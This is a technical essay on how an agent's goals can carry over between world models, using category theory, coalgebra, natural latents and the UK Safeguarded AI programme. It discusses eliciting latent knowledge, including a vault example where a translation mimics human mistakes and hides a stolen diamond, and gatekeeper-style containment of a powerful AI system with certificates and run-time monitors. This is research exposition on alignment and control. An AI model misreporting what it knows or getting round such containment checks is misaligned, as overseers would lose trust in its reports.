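The ideal gas law only approximates a model of bouncing atoms, so no exact morphism connects the two. Armstrong (2021), in *Underlying model of an imperfect morphism*, therefore requires only that a relation r link every world with positive probability in either model to some world with positive probability in the other. He measures the error by L(r), the smallest total change to the two probability distributions that would make r an exact morphism.

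For example, suppose a more accurate gas model has the same 16 worlds, but with probability 1/32 moved from the world with P = V = 4 to the world with P = V = 1. If r matches each world with itself, L(r) is 1/32 + 1/32 = 1/16. For any α we choose between 0 and 1, there is an underlying model whose marginals differ from the first model by αL(r) and from the second by (1 − α)L(r). Setting α = 1 treats the second model as correct and the first as the approximation.

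Armstrong suggests using L to measure how severe an ontological crisis is. A low value can mean that the old and new models make similar predictions, or that they differ only in unlikely situations. An agent may care a great deal about one of those situations, such as a reactor accident, so a low value isn't much reassurance about its goals. L also depends on the relation. If both distributions sum to 1 and we relate every world in one model to every world in the other, L is 0, although this relation doesn't identify which worlds correspond.

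A category theorist who examined the construction in 2022 argued that Armstrong had not yet settled on the right morphisms. Features within a model can be related by any probabilities, but worlds in different models are either compatible or not. This is why one morphism can have several underlying models. It is also unclear what it means for two models' worlds to be compatible if the models disagree about the world.

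Ordinary learning also fits badly. Suppose the agent learns that the temperature is 4. Three of the 16 worlds remain, and the natural relation matches each with itself. The other 13 worlds have no match, so the first inequality would require 13/16 ≤ 0. Armstrong's original post lists Bayesian updates as examples of morphisms, but he later concluded that they meet none of his conditions. They fit better in reverse, because each remaining world comes from exactly one old world.

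The critic suggests dropping the relation and using the joint distribution itself as the morphism, which would remove the ambiguity in the gas example. For finite models, such morphisms compose by the same formula that glues couplings together. The critic concedes that the marginals may not exist if a distribution is only partly defined. The repair doesn't seem to help with updates either. After the agent learns that the temperature is 4 and rescales the probabilities, a joint distribution would have to match 13/16 of the old probability with worlds at a different temperature.

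Armstrong's assessment in his slides for the summit, *“Generalised” models*, is similar. He writes that the formalism handles changes of environment well but doesn't integrate features or improvements to Q, which makes transitions between models harder to understand. This is a serious gap because the same slides describe most changes of model as a refinement followed by an improvement. Armstrong was "not fully sold on category theory", though he later said he learned from the exercise how general relations could connect models.

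### Commuting diagrams

Erik Jenner's *Good ontologies induce commutative diagrams* (2022) starts from a model's purpose. A robot that has to catch a ball needs a model that shows whether it is catching the ball and that contains enough information to predict the model's own next state, but the model needn't predict every pixel of the camera feed. If f sends each state of the world to a state of the model, the second requirement is that some step on the model makes the homomorphism square commute, at least approximately. Jenner's *Abstractions as morphisms between (co)algebras* (2023) explicitly treats abstractions as homomorphisms, and obtains versions for random transitions and for an agent's actions by changing the functor.

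One of his examples is an urn from which we draw red, green and blue balls without replacement. Suppose the urn starts with five of each color, and we have drawn five balls. If two were blue, three of the remaining ten are blue, so the number of blue balls drawn rises to 3 on the next draw with probability 3/10, regardless of how many of the other three were red. The number of blue balls drawn is therefore a good model, provided we also know how many balls we have drawn in total.

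The product of the number of red balls and the number of blue balls is a bad model. After five draws, the product is 4 in both of these cases:

| Balls drawn | Next product, with its probability |
|---|---|
| 4 blue, 1 red | 4 (5/10), 5 (1/10), 8 (4/10) |
| 2 blue, 2 red, 1 green | 4 (4/10), 6 (6/10) |

No step on the products can give both distributions, so if we care about the product, we have to keep more information. Since there are equally many red and blue balls, it is enough to record the number of draws and the two counts, without recording which count belongs to which color.

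The empty model, which has a single state, passes the test perfectly because it has nothing to predict. Jenner excludes it by requiring that the model determine how well the agent is doing. He would then like to choose the smallest model that meets both requirements, but leaves open when it is unique. For exact diagrams, we can answer this with coalgebra. If we treat the agent's score as an output and merge all behaviorally equivalent states, we get a model that every other suitable model can be reduced to. This doesn't work for approximate diagrams, because small differences between merged states can add up.

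The result also depends on which operation we want the model to reproduce. Jenner considers representing a real number by its 1,000th to 1,010th decimal digits. This works acceptably for addition, because carries from later digits usually change little. It fails for multiplication, because digits in many other positions affect those eleven digits of the product. The leading digits of a product depend mainly on the leading digits of its factors, which helps explain why computers use floating-point numbers.

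### Translating what an AI knows

Jenner hoped that diagrams would help with eliciting latent knowledge, the problem of getting an AI to report what it knows even when humans can't check the answer. The aim is a map t from the states of the AI's model to those of a human model. The standard example is a vault with a diamond in it. Suppose a thief may have taken the diamond and made the camera repeat an old picture. The AI's model has one state for "diamond in place" and another for "stolen, with a false picture". The human model has the states "safe" and "gone", and in "gone" it predicts a picture of an empty vault. The states don't change over time. The correct t sends "in place" to "safe" and "stolen" to "gone".

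Different parts of the diagram formed by the world, the AI's model and the human model lead to different requirements for t.

| Requirement | Translations it selects for the vault |
|---|---|
| t agrees with what humans would conclude from the camera | both states go to "safe" |
| Translating before or after a step gives the same human state | all four possible maps |
| Humans who start from the translated state predict their observations well | both states go to "safe" |

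A translation that meets the requirement in the first row is called a human simulator. It repeats human mistakes and wastes the AI's extra knowledge. Scott Viteri had proposed the requirement in the second row. Jenner objects that such a translation can simulate a world that is easy for humans to predict but has nothing to do with the real one. In the vault example, it may swap "safe" and "gone". The requirement in the third row involves the real world again. Jenner identifies it with an existing proposal called imitative generalization, in which humans use information from the AI to make better predictions. But in the vault example, the false answer "safe" predicts the picture correctly and the true answer "gone" does not.

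Jenner doubts that a simple extension of the framework will pick out the correct translation, and thinks some important structure is missing. The vault example supports this view. In it, the correct translation and the human simulator differ only when the humans' observations are misleading, so a requirement based on those observations can't favor the correct translation.

Jenner also compares his diagram with a stricter one, which he attributes to Wentworth, where the model must predict the world's next state and not just its own. Any abstraction that meets this stricter requirement also meets Jenner's, since we can predict the world's next state and then abstract it. The empty model usually fails it. A model may have to contain everything to predict nearby events, but noise wipes out most details over long distances, so a small summary may be enough to predict distant ones. The stricter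 requirement sets a lower limit on the information in a model without referring to a goal.

### Natural latents

A latent variable is one that a model uses to explain its observations but that the agent doesn't observe directly. Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, ask when one agent can be sure that its latent variable is a function of another agent's. Alice and Bob each have a model of two observables, X₁ and X₂, and they assign the same joint distribution to them. Alice's latent variable Λ is natural if it meets two conditions:

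- Mediation: X₁ and X₂ are independent given Λ.
- Redundancy: X₁ alone determines Λ, and so does X₂ alone.

Temperature is the main example. In a gas at equilibrium, we can estimate the temperature accurately from any large enough chunk, and the detailed states of two distant chunks are roughly independent once we know the temperature.

If Λ is natural, it is a function of every variable M that mediates between X₁ and X₂, whatever Bob's model looks like. To prove this, we use redundancy to write Λ = f₁(X₁) = f₂(X₂). Given a value of M, the observables are independent, so f₁(X₁) and f₂(X₂) are too. But these are the same variable, and a variable that is independent of itself has to be constant. Each value of M therefore fixes the value of Λ. ∎

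Conversely, suppose that Λ is a mediator and a function of every other mediator. X₁ and X₂ are independent given X₁, so X₁ is a mediator, and by the same argument so is X₂. Λ is therefore a function of each observable, which is the redundancy condition. So natural latents are the only mediators that Alice can be sure of translating into Bob's terms.

The theorem also has an approximate version, which measures errors in bits. The mediation error is how much information X₁ and X₂ still give about each other once we know the mediator. The redundancy error is the uncertainty about Λ that remains after we see only X₁ or only X₂. If these errors are at most ε and δ, the uncertainty about Λ given the mediator is at most ε + 2δ.

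### A coin with an unknown bias

Wentworth and Lorell apply the approximate theorem to a coin whose bias is equally likely to be any number from 0 to 1. Someone tosses it in two batches of 1,000. The bias mediates exactly between the batches, because the tosses are independent once we know it. Let Λ be the median of the first batch, which shows whether heads or tails was more common. The second batch almost always has the same median, and on average it leaves only 0.058 bits of uncertainty about Λ. The general theorem therefore bounds the uncertainty about Λ given the bias at about 0.12 bits. A more careful count of the errors lowers this bound to 0.058 bits, because the first batch determines its own median exactly.

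The median meets the redundancy condition well, but it isn't a natural latent. The batches share about 3.9 bits of information, because each narrows down the bias, and the median accounts for only about 0.94 bits of that. The bias is an exact mediator, but no finite number of tosses determines it exactly.

A coin with only two possible biases works better. Suppose it lands heads with probability 0.9 or 0.1, each equally likely, and we toss it in two batches of ten. The bias is again an exact mediator, and a single batch leaves about 0.003 bits of uncertainty about it. If Bob's model explains the tosses in some other way, perhaps by where the coin's weight lies, his variable must still determine the bias almost completely. A goal that depends on which bias the coin has can then be restated in his terms.

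Wentworth and Lorell also worked on a weaker redundancy condition, in which a second observable adds little information about Λ beyond what the first provides. Lorell later used AI systems to find a computer-checked proof that whenever a variable approximately meets both this weaker condition and mediation, some variable determined by the observables approximately meets the original conditions. The total error grows by at most a constant factor, initially 1,771 and soon reduced to 96. That is still too large to be useful for the coin with a continuous bias, where the errors under the weaker conditions total about one bit. The resulting bound is about 96 bits, but the batches share only 3.9 bits.

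### What the assumptions exclude

Exact natural latents are rare. If every combination of values for X₁ and X₂ is possible, f₁(X₁) = f₂(X₂) can hold only if both functions are constant, and a constant is a mediator only if the observables are independent. *Two classical answers to what do two variables share* (2026) connects mediation and redundancy to two older measures of common information, due to Wyner and to Gács and Körner, and notes that generic distributions have no exact natural latent. *Approximate natural latents have exact prices* (2026) gives the example of two cameras in opposite corners of a room. The room's contents would be the natural latent, but with one percent noise they are no longer an exact one, so the size of the errors matters in practice.

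The assumption that Alice and Bob make the same predictions is also hard to relax. In *Natural Latents Are Not Robust To Tiny Mixtures* (2024), Wentworth and Lorell consider a channel with a million bits of input and a million bits of output. Alice is almost certain that the channel copies its input, and Bob is almost certain that it outputs random noise unrelated to the input, but each gives the other's hypothesis probability 2⁻⁵⁰. Alice's natural latent is the entire million-bit message, while Bob's is empty. Yet the Kullback–Leibler divergence between their predictions is only about 50 bits, so a short run of evidence could turn either agent's view into the other's. One can reply that such different hypotheses should have different latents. But an agent that learns something surprising still can't assume that its old concepts will survive just because the evidence was brief.

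Bob's variable also has to account for all the dependence between the observables, and the agents must agree on how to divide what they observe into X₁ and X₂. The theorem guarantees that a translation exists, but Alice and Bob still have to find out which of their variables correspond. The theorem also doesn't cover goals about things the observables don't reveal. For example, if two cameras in the vault both repeat old pictures, those pictures don't determine whether the diamond is there.

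### What each proposal leaves to choice

| Proposal | Held fixed | Left to choice |
|---|---|---|
| Generalised models | the probabilities in each model | which worlds are related, and often how likely each related pair is |
| Commuting diagrams | the operation that the model must reproduce | the agent's objective, which part of the diagram must commute, and how to measure errors |
| Natural latents | the predictions about two observables | which observables to use, and how much error to accept |

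In de Blanc's corridors, the mapping depends on these choices. For a generalised model, we could relate the old and new cells that give the same sensor reading. The old right end then corresponds to the new right end, but only because we chose that relation. Jenner's approach would require a map that commutes with the robot's moves. No such map preserves the readings exactly, so the answer depends on how we measure the errors.

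Natural latents don't apply to the corridors as a whole, because the two models predict different readings after some sequences of moves. But suppose the robot takes two readings in the same cell, and both models give the three possible readings the same probabilities. The two readings always agree, and they are independent once we know their common value, so this value is a natural latent. The robot's goal of standing at the right end therefore carries over to the new corridor without minimizing a score, but the goal of standing in the old cell 3 doesn't, because the robot gets the same reading there as in cell 2.

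## Agents, environments and the Safeguarded AI programme

The corridor that de Blanc's robot moves through is a system whose inputs are the robot's moves. The robot is a second system, which turns sensor readings into moves. What happens depends on how the two are connected. Category theorists have developed a general account of such connections. This account is central to Safeguarded AI, a £59 million British research programme on verifying what AI systems produce.

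### Polynomial functors and lenses

Niu and Spivak (2023), in *Polynomial Functors*, start from interfaces. An interface has a set of positions, which are the outputs a system can show. For each position i it also has a set p[i] of directions, which are the inputs the system accepts while it shows i. The corresponding polynomial functor is

p(X) = the disjoint union, over all positions i, of X^p[i].

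An element of p(X) is a position together with one element of X for each direction there. Niu and Spivak's example is a stopwatch app with three positions. At zero, only the "start" button works. While the watch is running, "lap" and "stop" work, and once it has stopped, "start" and "reset" work. The functor is X + X² + X², with one term for each position and one factor X for each button. A coalgebra of this type gives every state a position and a next state for each button available there. If O is the set of positions and they all accept the same set of inputs I, the functor is O × X^I, the type of a deterministic machine with outputs.

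A lens from p to q connects an inner interface to an outer one. It has two parts:

- a function f that sends each position of p to a position of q;
- for each position i of p, a function that sends each direction in q[f(i)] back to a direction in p[i].

Outputs therefore travel outward and inputs inward. Suppose we put the stopwatch in a case with a light and a single button. The light is on while the watch runs, and the button presses "stop" if the watch is running and "start" otherwise. The case is a lens, and someone who can use only the case can never reset the watch. Niu and Spivak show that lenses between polynomial functors are the same as natural transformations between them, which we used earlier to translate one type of system into another.

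A machine with states S, outputs O and inputs I consists of two functions, return: S → O and update: S × I → S. Together they form a coalgebra S → O × S^I. They also form a lens from S × X^S to O × X^I. Its outward part is return, and its inward part is update, which takes the current state and an input to the next state. *Learners' Languages* (2021) states this correspondence as a proposition, and *Compositional Dynamics in Learning and Mechanics* (2026) uses it to turn interfaces into types of coalgebra. Coalgebra homomorphisms let us compare machines, and composing lenses lets us plug a machine into a larger one.

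The lens description needs extra information before we can run the machine. In S × X^S, the states appear once as positions and once as directions, and the functor alone doesn't record which direction leads to which state. Niu and Spivak supply this information separately.

### Wiring a thermostat to a room

Let the room's state be its temperature t, a whole number from 15 to 22, which is also its output. Its input is the heater signal. "On" raises the temperature by one degree, to a maximum of 22, and "off" lowers it by one degree, to a minimum of 15. The room has type T × X^M, where T is the set of temperatures and M = {on, off}.

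The thermostat has type M × X^T. Its state is the signal it sends, and its input is the temperature.

| Temperature read | Next signal if now on | Next signal if now off |
|---|---|---|
| 18 or less | on | on |
| 19 | on | off |
| 20 or more | off | off |

We first put the two machines side by side without connecting them. The combined machine has states (t, m), shows both outputs, and takes a signal for the room and a temperature for the thermostat. We then apply a wiring lens. Its outward part sends the outputs (t, m) to t, so an observer sees only the temperature. Its inward part sends m to the room and t to the thermostat. Nothing comes in from outside, so the result has type T × X, and its step is

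(t, m) ↦ (the room's next temperature under m, the thermostat's next signal after reading t).

From 19 degrees with the heater on, the system goes through eight states and returns to the start:

(19, on) → (20, on) → (21, off) → (20, off) → (19, off) → (18, off) → (17, on) → (18, on) → (19, on).

The temperature ranges from 17 to 21, although the thermostat reacts at 18 and 20. Both machines update at the same moment, so each change of signal reaches the room one step late.

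We could also have closed the system completely, with a wiring lens that exposes nothing to the outside. All heating systems would then be behaviorally equivalent, because nothing about them would be observable.

### Composing in one direction and comparing in the other

*Double Categories of Open Dynamical Systems (Extended Abstract)* (Myers, 2020) treats wiring and comparison together using a double category, which has two kinds of arrows, and squares that relate them. One kind of arrow plugs the variables of some systems into the parameters of others, as the wiring lens does. The other kind is a map between systems, which generalizes a homomorphism by allowing the interfaces to differ.

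Lynch, Myers and colleagues (2026), in *Clock systems for stochastic and non-deterministic categorical systems theories*, write out these maps. A map from one machine to another consists of a function h on states, a function a that translates outputs, and a function b that translates an input given the current output. For every state s and input i, it must satisfy

return₂(h(s)) = a(return₁(s)) and
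h(update₁(s, i)) = update₂(h(s), b(return₁(s), i)).

If a and b change nothing, this is the homomorphism square for deterministic machines.

The squares in the double category are conditions on wirings, requiring that translating the parts' signals and then wiring the parts gives the same result as wiring them and then translating. Suppose we replace the room with one that reports Fahrenheit. If we also convert the thermostat's input, the condition holds, and the maps between the parts combine into a map between the wholes. The condition fails if we convert only the room's output, because the thermostat would read the room's minimum of 15 degrees Celsius as 59 and never turn the heater on.

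We can use these definitions to check what happens when we replace a part. Suppose a digital thermostat stores its last reading r as well as its signal m, but chooses its next signal by the same table. Forgetting r is a homomorphism from the digital thermostat to the simple one, so states with the same signal behave alike in the two devices. When the digital thermostat is connected to the room, the combined system has states (t, m, r). Forgetting r is again a homomorphism, because r affects neither the signal nor the room. The two heating systems therefore show the same temperatures forever if they start with the same t and m.

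For the general proof, suppose homomorphisms f and g send the states x and y of two thermostats to the same state of a third.

1. Before we connect anything, the room and the thermostat step separately. The functions that apply f or g to the thermostat and leave the room's state alone are therefore homomorphisms, and they send (t, x) and (t, y) to the same pair.
2. The wiring is a lens and so a natural transformation, which preserves homomorphisms.

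So (t, x) and (t, y) are still equivalent after wiring. ∎ The argument works for any wiring and any number of parts. *Learners' Languages* combines the facts behind both steps in the statement that the map sending each polynomial functor to its category of coalgebras is a functor and is compatible with placing systems side by side.

The converse is false. Suppose a faulty thermostat leaves its signal unchanged when it reads 22 degrees. It isn't equivalent to the original, but if both start at (19, on), the two heating systems behave identically because the temperature never reaches 22. If the room starts at 22 with the heater on, the faulty thermostat keeps it there. Testing an AI agent in a simulated environment of the kind Rosas and colleagues study has the same limit, because an agent that passes may still differ from the intended one on inputs the environment never produces.

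### Behaviors as maps

Lynch and colleagues explain that a trajectory of a machine is also a map. It is a map to the machine from a clock whose state is a number n, and which outputs n and moves to n + 1. The map assigns a state, an output and an input to every n, and by the two equations above, each state follows from the one before. A map from a machine with a single state gives a steady state, which is one that stays the same under some constant input.

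Myers proves that all behaviors of this kind compose "according to the laws of matrix arithmetic". The steady states of our heating system illustrate this. For each signal m and temperature t, let R(m, t) be the number of steady states the room has when it receives m and shows t. The only nonzero entries are R(on, 22) = 1 and R(off, 15) = 1. Let C(t, m) be the number of steady states of the thermostat when it reads t and sends m. The number of steady states of the whole is the sum of R(m, t) · C(t, m) over all m and t, which is

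R(on, 22) · C(22, on) + R(off, 15) · C(15, off) = 1 · 0 + 1 · 0 = 0.

The system never settles, as we saw from its cycle. With a weaker heater that can't raise the temperature above 19, the relevant entries would be R(on, 19) = 1 and C(19, on) = 1, so the system would have one steady state, in which the heater is always on.

### The double operadic theory

Machines that pass signals along wires are only one kind of system. If a door connects two rooms, heat can flow either way, and neither room's temperature is simply an input to the other. Libkind and Myers (2025), in *Towards a double operadic theory of systems*, cover three ways of composing systems:

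- generalized machines, which compose by lenses;
- systems that share variables, as in the control theory of Jan Willems and in some formulations of mechanics;
- diagrams that one glues together at marked points, such as Petri nets, in which tokens move between places when events occur.

Older approaches handled composition well but often left out the maps between systems. An operad, for example, describes how to build one thing out of several, and its operations can serve as wiring diagrams, but it doesn't represent a coarse model of a system or a trajectory. Coalgebra emphasizes maps instead. Libkind and Myers call its study of them "highly successful", but much of that work doesn't consider how to compose the systems. Their own theory has interfaces, interactions and systems, with maps between all three.

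The theory includes coalgebras for many functors F, with steps of the form S × I → F(S). It mainly requires a uniform way to combine an element of F(S) and an element of F(S′) into an element of F(S × S′), so that two systems can take a step side by side. For sets of possible next states, we take all pairs. For probabilities, we usually draw the two next states independently. If a power cut can affect both the heater and the thermostat, we can't treat their failures as independent, so we have to add the power supply to the model as a third part.

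Libkind and Myers say that one can often derive some of a composite's behaviors from its parts and then study what is missing.

The foundations also needed a correction. In a double category, arrows in one direction compose strictly, while arrows in the other may compose only up to isomorphism. Spans belong in the second direction because composing them involves choosing a pullback, so different ways of bracketing three spans give isomorphic rather than identical results. *Twisted double functors and loosely discrete opfibrations* (Lambert, Myers and Patterson, 2026) explains that Myers's earlier paper had placed spans in the strict direction. Libkind and Myers resolved the problem in 2025, and the 2026 paper gives another construction that places spans in the second direction.

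### Random and nondeterministic machines

The simple clock doesn't work for random machines. It moves from n to n + 1 with certainty, so a map from it can reach only next states that have probability 1 and can't represent a run of coin tosses.

Lynch and colleagues solve this with a clock that generates randomness. In one version, its state is a list of random seeds, and each step adds a new seed to the end. For a machine that tosses a fair coin, each seed is heads or tails with probability 1/2, and a map sends each list to its last seed. Adding a seed then gives heads or tails with probability 1/2, as the machine requires. They prove that the maps from a more general version of this clock correspond exactly to the usual random processes that follow the machine's transition probabilities. Myers's results on composition then also apply to random behaviors.

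In this theory, the machines may be random, but the wirings and the translations between interfaces may not. The theorem depends on this restriction. To model a noisy wire between the room and the thermostat, we could include the noise in the thermostat's update.

For nondeterministic machines, the clock adds any seed from a set, with no probabilities. Lynch and colleagues know of no established definition of behavior to compare this with, and leave readers to judge whether theirs is useful. They leave two harder cases to future work: imprecise probability, where the model gives a range of probability distributions, and random change in continuous time.

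### When a machine counts as an agent

Nothing so far distinguishes the thermostat from the room. Each is a machine that turns inputs into outputs, and the wiring treats them alike. Martin Biehl and Nathaniel Virgo propose a distinction in *Interpreting Systems as Solving POMDPs* (2022). A POMDP, or partially observable Markov decision process, is a decision problem in which actions earn rewards that depend on a hidden state, and the agent receives only observations related to that state. Biehl and Virgo define an agent as a machine together with an interpretation of it as solving such a problem. The interpretation assigns each state of the machine a belief about the hidden state and has to meet two conditions:

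- when the machine receives an observation, its belief changes according to Bayes' rule;
- the machine's output in each state is an optimal action given its belief.

A simpler thermostat turns the heater on after reading "cold" and off after reading "warm". Suppose the weather is cold or warm with equal probability at each step, independently of the past, and 10% of readings are wrong. The reward is 1 for heating in cold weather or not heating in warm weather, and 0 otherwise. We assign the state "on" the belief that the weather is cold with probability 0.9, and the state "off" the belief that it is cold with probability 0.1. These beliefs are correct after each reading, and the thermostat's actions are optimal, so it is an agent under this interpretation.

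The way a machine changes state limits which problems it can be interpreted as solving. The thermostat, for example, cannot be interpreted as solving a problem in which the weather never changes. Each further reading of "cold" would have to strengthen any belief short of certainty, but the thermostat has only two states in which to store beliefs. If it were certain, no reading could change its belief, so it would have no reason to switch the heater off.

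But one machine may have many interpretations. We could also suppose that the thermostat's sensor is wrong 90% of the time and that the reward is for heating in warm weather. After reading "cold", the thermostat would believe that the weather is probably warm, so turning the heater on would again be optimal. If the reward is the same whatever happens, every action is optimal and the second condition is always met. The definition therefore makes agency relative to an interpretation, and we need further grounds for choosing one before we can say what a machine is really trying to do.

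Toby St Clere Smithe's *Structured Active Inference* (2024) starts from the agent's model instead. Active inference is a theory from neuroscience in which an agent forms beliefs and chooses actions using a generative model, which is a model of how its observations arise. In Smithe's version, the generative model is a system with an interface, and the agent controls that model much as the thermostat controls the room. Because interfaces can be polynomial functors, the available actions can depend on the situation. Goals can be logical statements, which would make it easier to verify an agent's policy. Smithe describes how to build an agent for a given model and goal, whereas Biehl and Virgo ask whether an existing machine can be interpreted as an agent.

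### The origins of Safeguarded AI

Safeguarded AI is probably the largest attempt to put this mathematics to practical use. The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) funds it, and David Dalrymple, known as davidad, was its first director. Baez (2025), in *Safeguarded AI Meeting*, compares the original plan to "a mathematical box that can contain a powerful genie". People would give a powerful but contained AI system a precise problem, and only an answer that passed a check would leave the box. The plan didn't depend on how the AI system worked inside.

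The check needs a world model, a specification and a certificate. The world model describes how the system behaves, as our two machines do. The specification describes which behaviors are acceptable, such as those in which the temperature stays between 17 and 21. The certificate is evidence that the model meets the specification. For the heating system, a list of the eight states in its cycle is enough. To check it, one confirms that the starting state is on the list, that every listed temperature is in range, and that each listed state leads to another state on the list. Finding a certificate can be hard, but checking it takes only one step from each state, as with a bisimulation.

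For a random system, a certificate can be a function that assigns each state a nonnegative number. The number must be at least 1 in every unacceptable state, and its expected value must never increase from one step to the next. The function's value at the starting state is an upper bound on the probability of ever reaching an unacceptable state. An AI system can search for such a function, perhaps a neural network, while people rely only on the program that checks it.

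In March 2024, researchers met in Birmingham to work out the theory. According to ARIA's *Programme Discussion Report* (2024), a consensus was emerging that systems and specifications should form two different double categories. Both would use spans to describe sets of trajectories, and a certificate would be a map from the system's span to the specification's. In the heating example, this map sends each of the system's trajectories to the same trajectory in the set the specification allows. The participants thought the most critical feature to model was imprecise probabilities of reaching a state.

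ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* page lists 22 theory projects. Myers leads one on double categorical systems theory, and Filippo Bonchi, who co-wrote the paper on coalgebraic metrics discussed earlier, leads "Monoidal Coalgebraic Metrics". "Monoidal" refers to placing systems side by side. Distances that respect this operation and the wiring would let engineers bound the error of a whole system by the errors of its parts. This would usefully extend the theorem about replacing parts, which covers only exact equivalence. Rosas leads a project on world models at several levels of abstraction.

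In February, Corfield (2025) put the double operadic theory "at the centre of our approach" in *Category-theoretic systems theory*. Matteo Capucci, another participant, called the work "next-gen control theory" in a comment on Baez's post. He wrote that much of it combines existing methods and that the novelty is mostly in doing everything at once. The programme uses some of Baez's mathematics, but he chose not to take part. He thought the work might make AI better but could also have bad effects, since such general mathematics is easy to repurpose.

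### The change of direction

ARIA had set aside £18 million for a non-profit organization to develop the machine learning side of the programme. It cancelled that part and moved the money to software tools for modeling and verification. In *Safeguarded AI*, the programme thesis of May 2026, Nora Ammann, now the programme's director, writes that ARIA did this because AI had advanced faster than expected and because timely international agreement to deploy powerful AI only through a gatekeeper had become less likely. The programme now aims to make society more resilient by verifying software, hardware and infrastructure, starting with cybersecurity. It is due to end in late 2027.

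The theory work also narrowed. In November 2025, *Safeguarded AI (Part 2)*, a post on Baez's blog Azimuth, reported that all but a few teams had been cut off from the main project and could do as they liked. The main project retained a software core for programming with category theory, the double operadic theory, and example applications. Baez apologized in advance for any errors in this account. ARIA lists Bonchi's project as active, which is compatible with the account because a project can continue outside the main one. Dalrymple announced his departure in April 2026, according to *Alignment with Awakening*, The Cognitive Revolution's interview with him.

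Ammann describes the theoretical goal as a "meta-ontology", a common framework for expressing and combining many modeling languages, such as differential equations, Markov processes and Petri nets. She compares it to the relational model of 1970, on which modern databases rest. The framework should handle infinite state spaces, and dynamics that are deterministic, random or nondeterministic. It should cover both ordinary probabilities and Knightian uncertainty, in which the probabilities are unknown. Examples under development include an industrial gas supply chain, a fleet of trucks and a semiconductor factory, which Ink & Switch's *SDCPNs* models with an extended kind of Petri net.

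Myers, Libkind, Capucci and others were to explain the whole theory in a document of about 300 pages by September 2026. In July, according to The Cognitive Revolution, it was still due in September. No public version was easy to find by early December, so its results can't be judged yet. The published papers establish a good deal about composing deterministic and random machines in discrete time. They don't yet cover everything Ammann describes, since Lynch and colleagues still listed imprecise probability and continuous-time random systems as future work in 2026.

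### Specifications and values

A certificate is proved for a model, so it may not hold for the real room if the model is inaccurate. Suppose someone opens a window and the room loses two degrees per step when the heater is off. From (21, off), the temperature falls to 19, 17 and then 15, outside the certified range, even though the certificate was correct for the original model. The programme plans to use run-time monitors to detect such cases by checking whether new observations fit the model.

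A certificate also depends on the specification. Ammann points out that as AI systems take over the search for proofs, trust comes to depend on the specifications and assumptions, so people need to audit these most carefully. People still choose what to specify. One part of the programme draws on economics, psychology and social choice theory to study how those affected could deliberate about acceptable risks and how to combine their preferences. Another develops software that helps people express their goals and revise their specifications as they learn more.

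This division of labor leaves de Blanc's problem largely unsolved. A common framework would let us describe the four-cell and five-cell corridors in the same language, and state and check a proposed map between the two models. A monitor would detect sensor readings that the four-cell model rules out. But if the specification was "stand in cell 4", neither the monitor nor the old certificate shows whether the people who wrote it cared about the end of the corridor or about the distance from the start. Under the programme, they have to say which they meant.

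## How far behavior determines an agent's values in a new model

De Blanc's score allowed several equally good translations of the robot's goal, but coalgebra seems to offer one that requires no choices. If two models have the same type and this type has a final coalgebra P, each model has a unique homomorphism into P, and two states correspond when these homomorphisms send them to the same state of P. This method doesn't require picking a relation between the models, weighing errors in moves against errors in readings, or running a search that may stop at a local optimum. It also doesn't depend on how the states are named.

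A goal stored as a utility function on P would therefore remain defined whenever the agent replaced one model with another. This is the best case for a formal solution to ontological crises, and this approach works for some goals.

### Goals that carry over exactly

Let U be a utility function on the old model X, and let !_X be the homomorphism from X to P. There is a function V on P with U = V ∘ !_X if and only if U gives behaviorally equivalent states the same value.

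One direction is immediate, because equivalent states have the same image in P. For the other, set V(!_X(x)) = U(x) for every old state x. If two states have the same image, they are equivalent, so U gives them the same value and the definition is consistent. Outside the image of X, V can take any values. ∎

Now let y be a state of a new model Y. If y is equivalent to an old state x, then

V(!_Y(y)) = V(!_X(x)) = U(x),

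whichever V we chose. If y has no equivalent in X, its image lies where V is arbitrary, so the old goal doesn't determine its utility.

For finite models, we can check the condition without constructing P. We treat the two models as one system and merge as many states as possible. According to *Efficient Coalgebraic Partition Refinement* (2017), this identifies all equivalent states, so we only need to check whether U is constant on each merged group.

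The condition becomes stricter if the agent is uncertain about the current state. In the box with two hidden bits, reading either bit resets both to 0. The states 00, 01, 10 and 11 all behave differently, so the theorem allows a goal that gives 11 utility 1 and the others 0. But suppose one agent thinks 01 and 10 are equally likely, and another thinks 00 and 11 are. Both expect the first bit they read to be 1 with probability 1/2, and every later bit to be 0. They predict the same observations, but the first agent's expected utility is 0 and the second's is 1/2.

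Vanessa Kosoy's *Reinforcement learning with imperceptible rewards* (2019) excludes such goals. Kosoy assigns rewards to "instrumental states", which specify the probabilities of future observations under every course of action. Such a reward function applies to every model automatically. It must be continuous, and the reward of a mixture of states must be the average of their rewards. Kosoy proves that a reward function meets these conditions exactly when some experiment can estimate it correctly on average. In the example, no experiment can read both bits.

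The agent does not have to see the reward while earning it. In one of Kosoy's examples, an agent makes paperclips inside a closed box. Opening a shutter shows the paperclips but also makes the machinery ruin them, so the agent has to leave the shutter closed most of the time.

### Bounds for states with no equivalent

No cell of the five-cell corridor is equivalent to any cell of the four-cell one, so the exact theorem gives the robot no utilities at all. A behavioral distance d can fill the gap if we assume that states that behave almost alike have almost the same utility. Suppose that

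|U(x) − U(x′)| ≤ L · d(x, x′)

for all old states x and x′, and require the same inequality, with the same L, after we extend U to the new states. The utility of a new state y must then lie between

max over x of (U(x) − L · d(x, y)) and min over x of (U(x) + L · d(x, y)).

These bounds follow from applying the inequality to y and each old state. They never contradict each other, because the triangle inequality gives

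U(x) − U(x′) ≤ L · d(x, x′) ≤ L · d(x, y) + L · d(x′, y).

These bounds are also the best possible. If we give every new state its lower bound, the resulting function satisfies the inequality, and the same is true if we use the upper bounds. Weighted averages of these two functions also satisfy it and reach every value in between. If y is equivalent to an old state x, the distance between them is 0 and both bounds equal U(x), as in the exact theorem.

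For the corridors, let the distance between two cells be 1 if their readings differ. Otherwise, let it be cⁿ, where c is the discount factor and n is the length of the shortest sequence of moves after which the readings differ. The old right end has utility 1 and the other old cells have utility 0. No other old cell has the same reading as the right end, so the right end is at distance 1 from each of them, and L = 1 is enough.

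The new right end gives the same reading as the old one until the robot has moved left three times, so their distance is c³. The cell next to the new right end is at distance c² from old cell 3, because their readings first differ after two moves to the left.

| New cell | Bounds | c = 0.5 | c = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | [0, c³] | [0, 0.125] | [0, 0.729] |
| 2 | [0, c²] | [0, 0.25] | [0, 0.81] |
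| 3 | [0, c] | [0, 0.5] | [0, 0.9] |
| 4 | [0, c²] | [0, 0.25] | [0, 0.81] |
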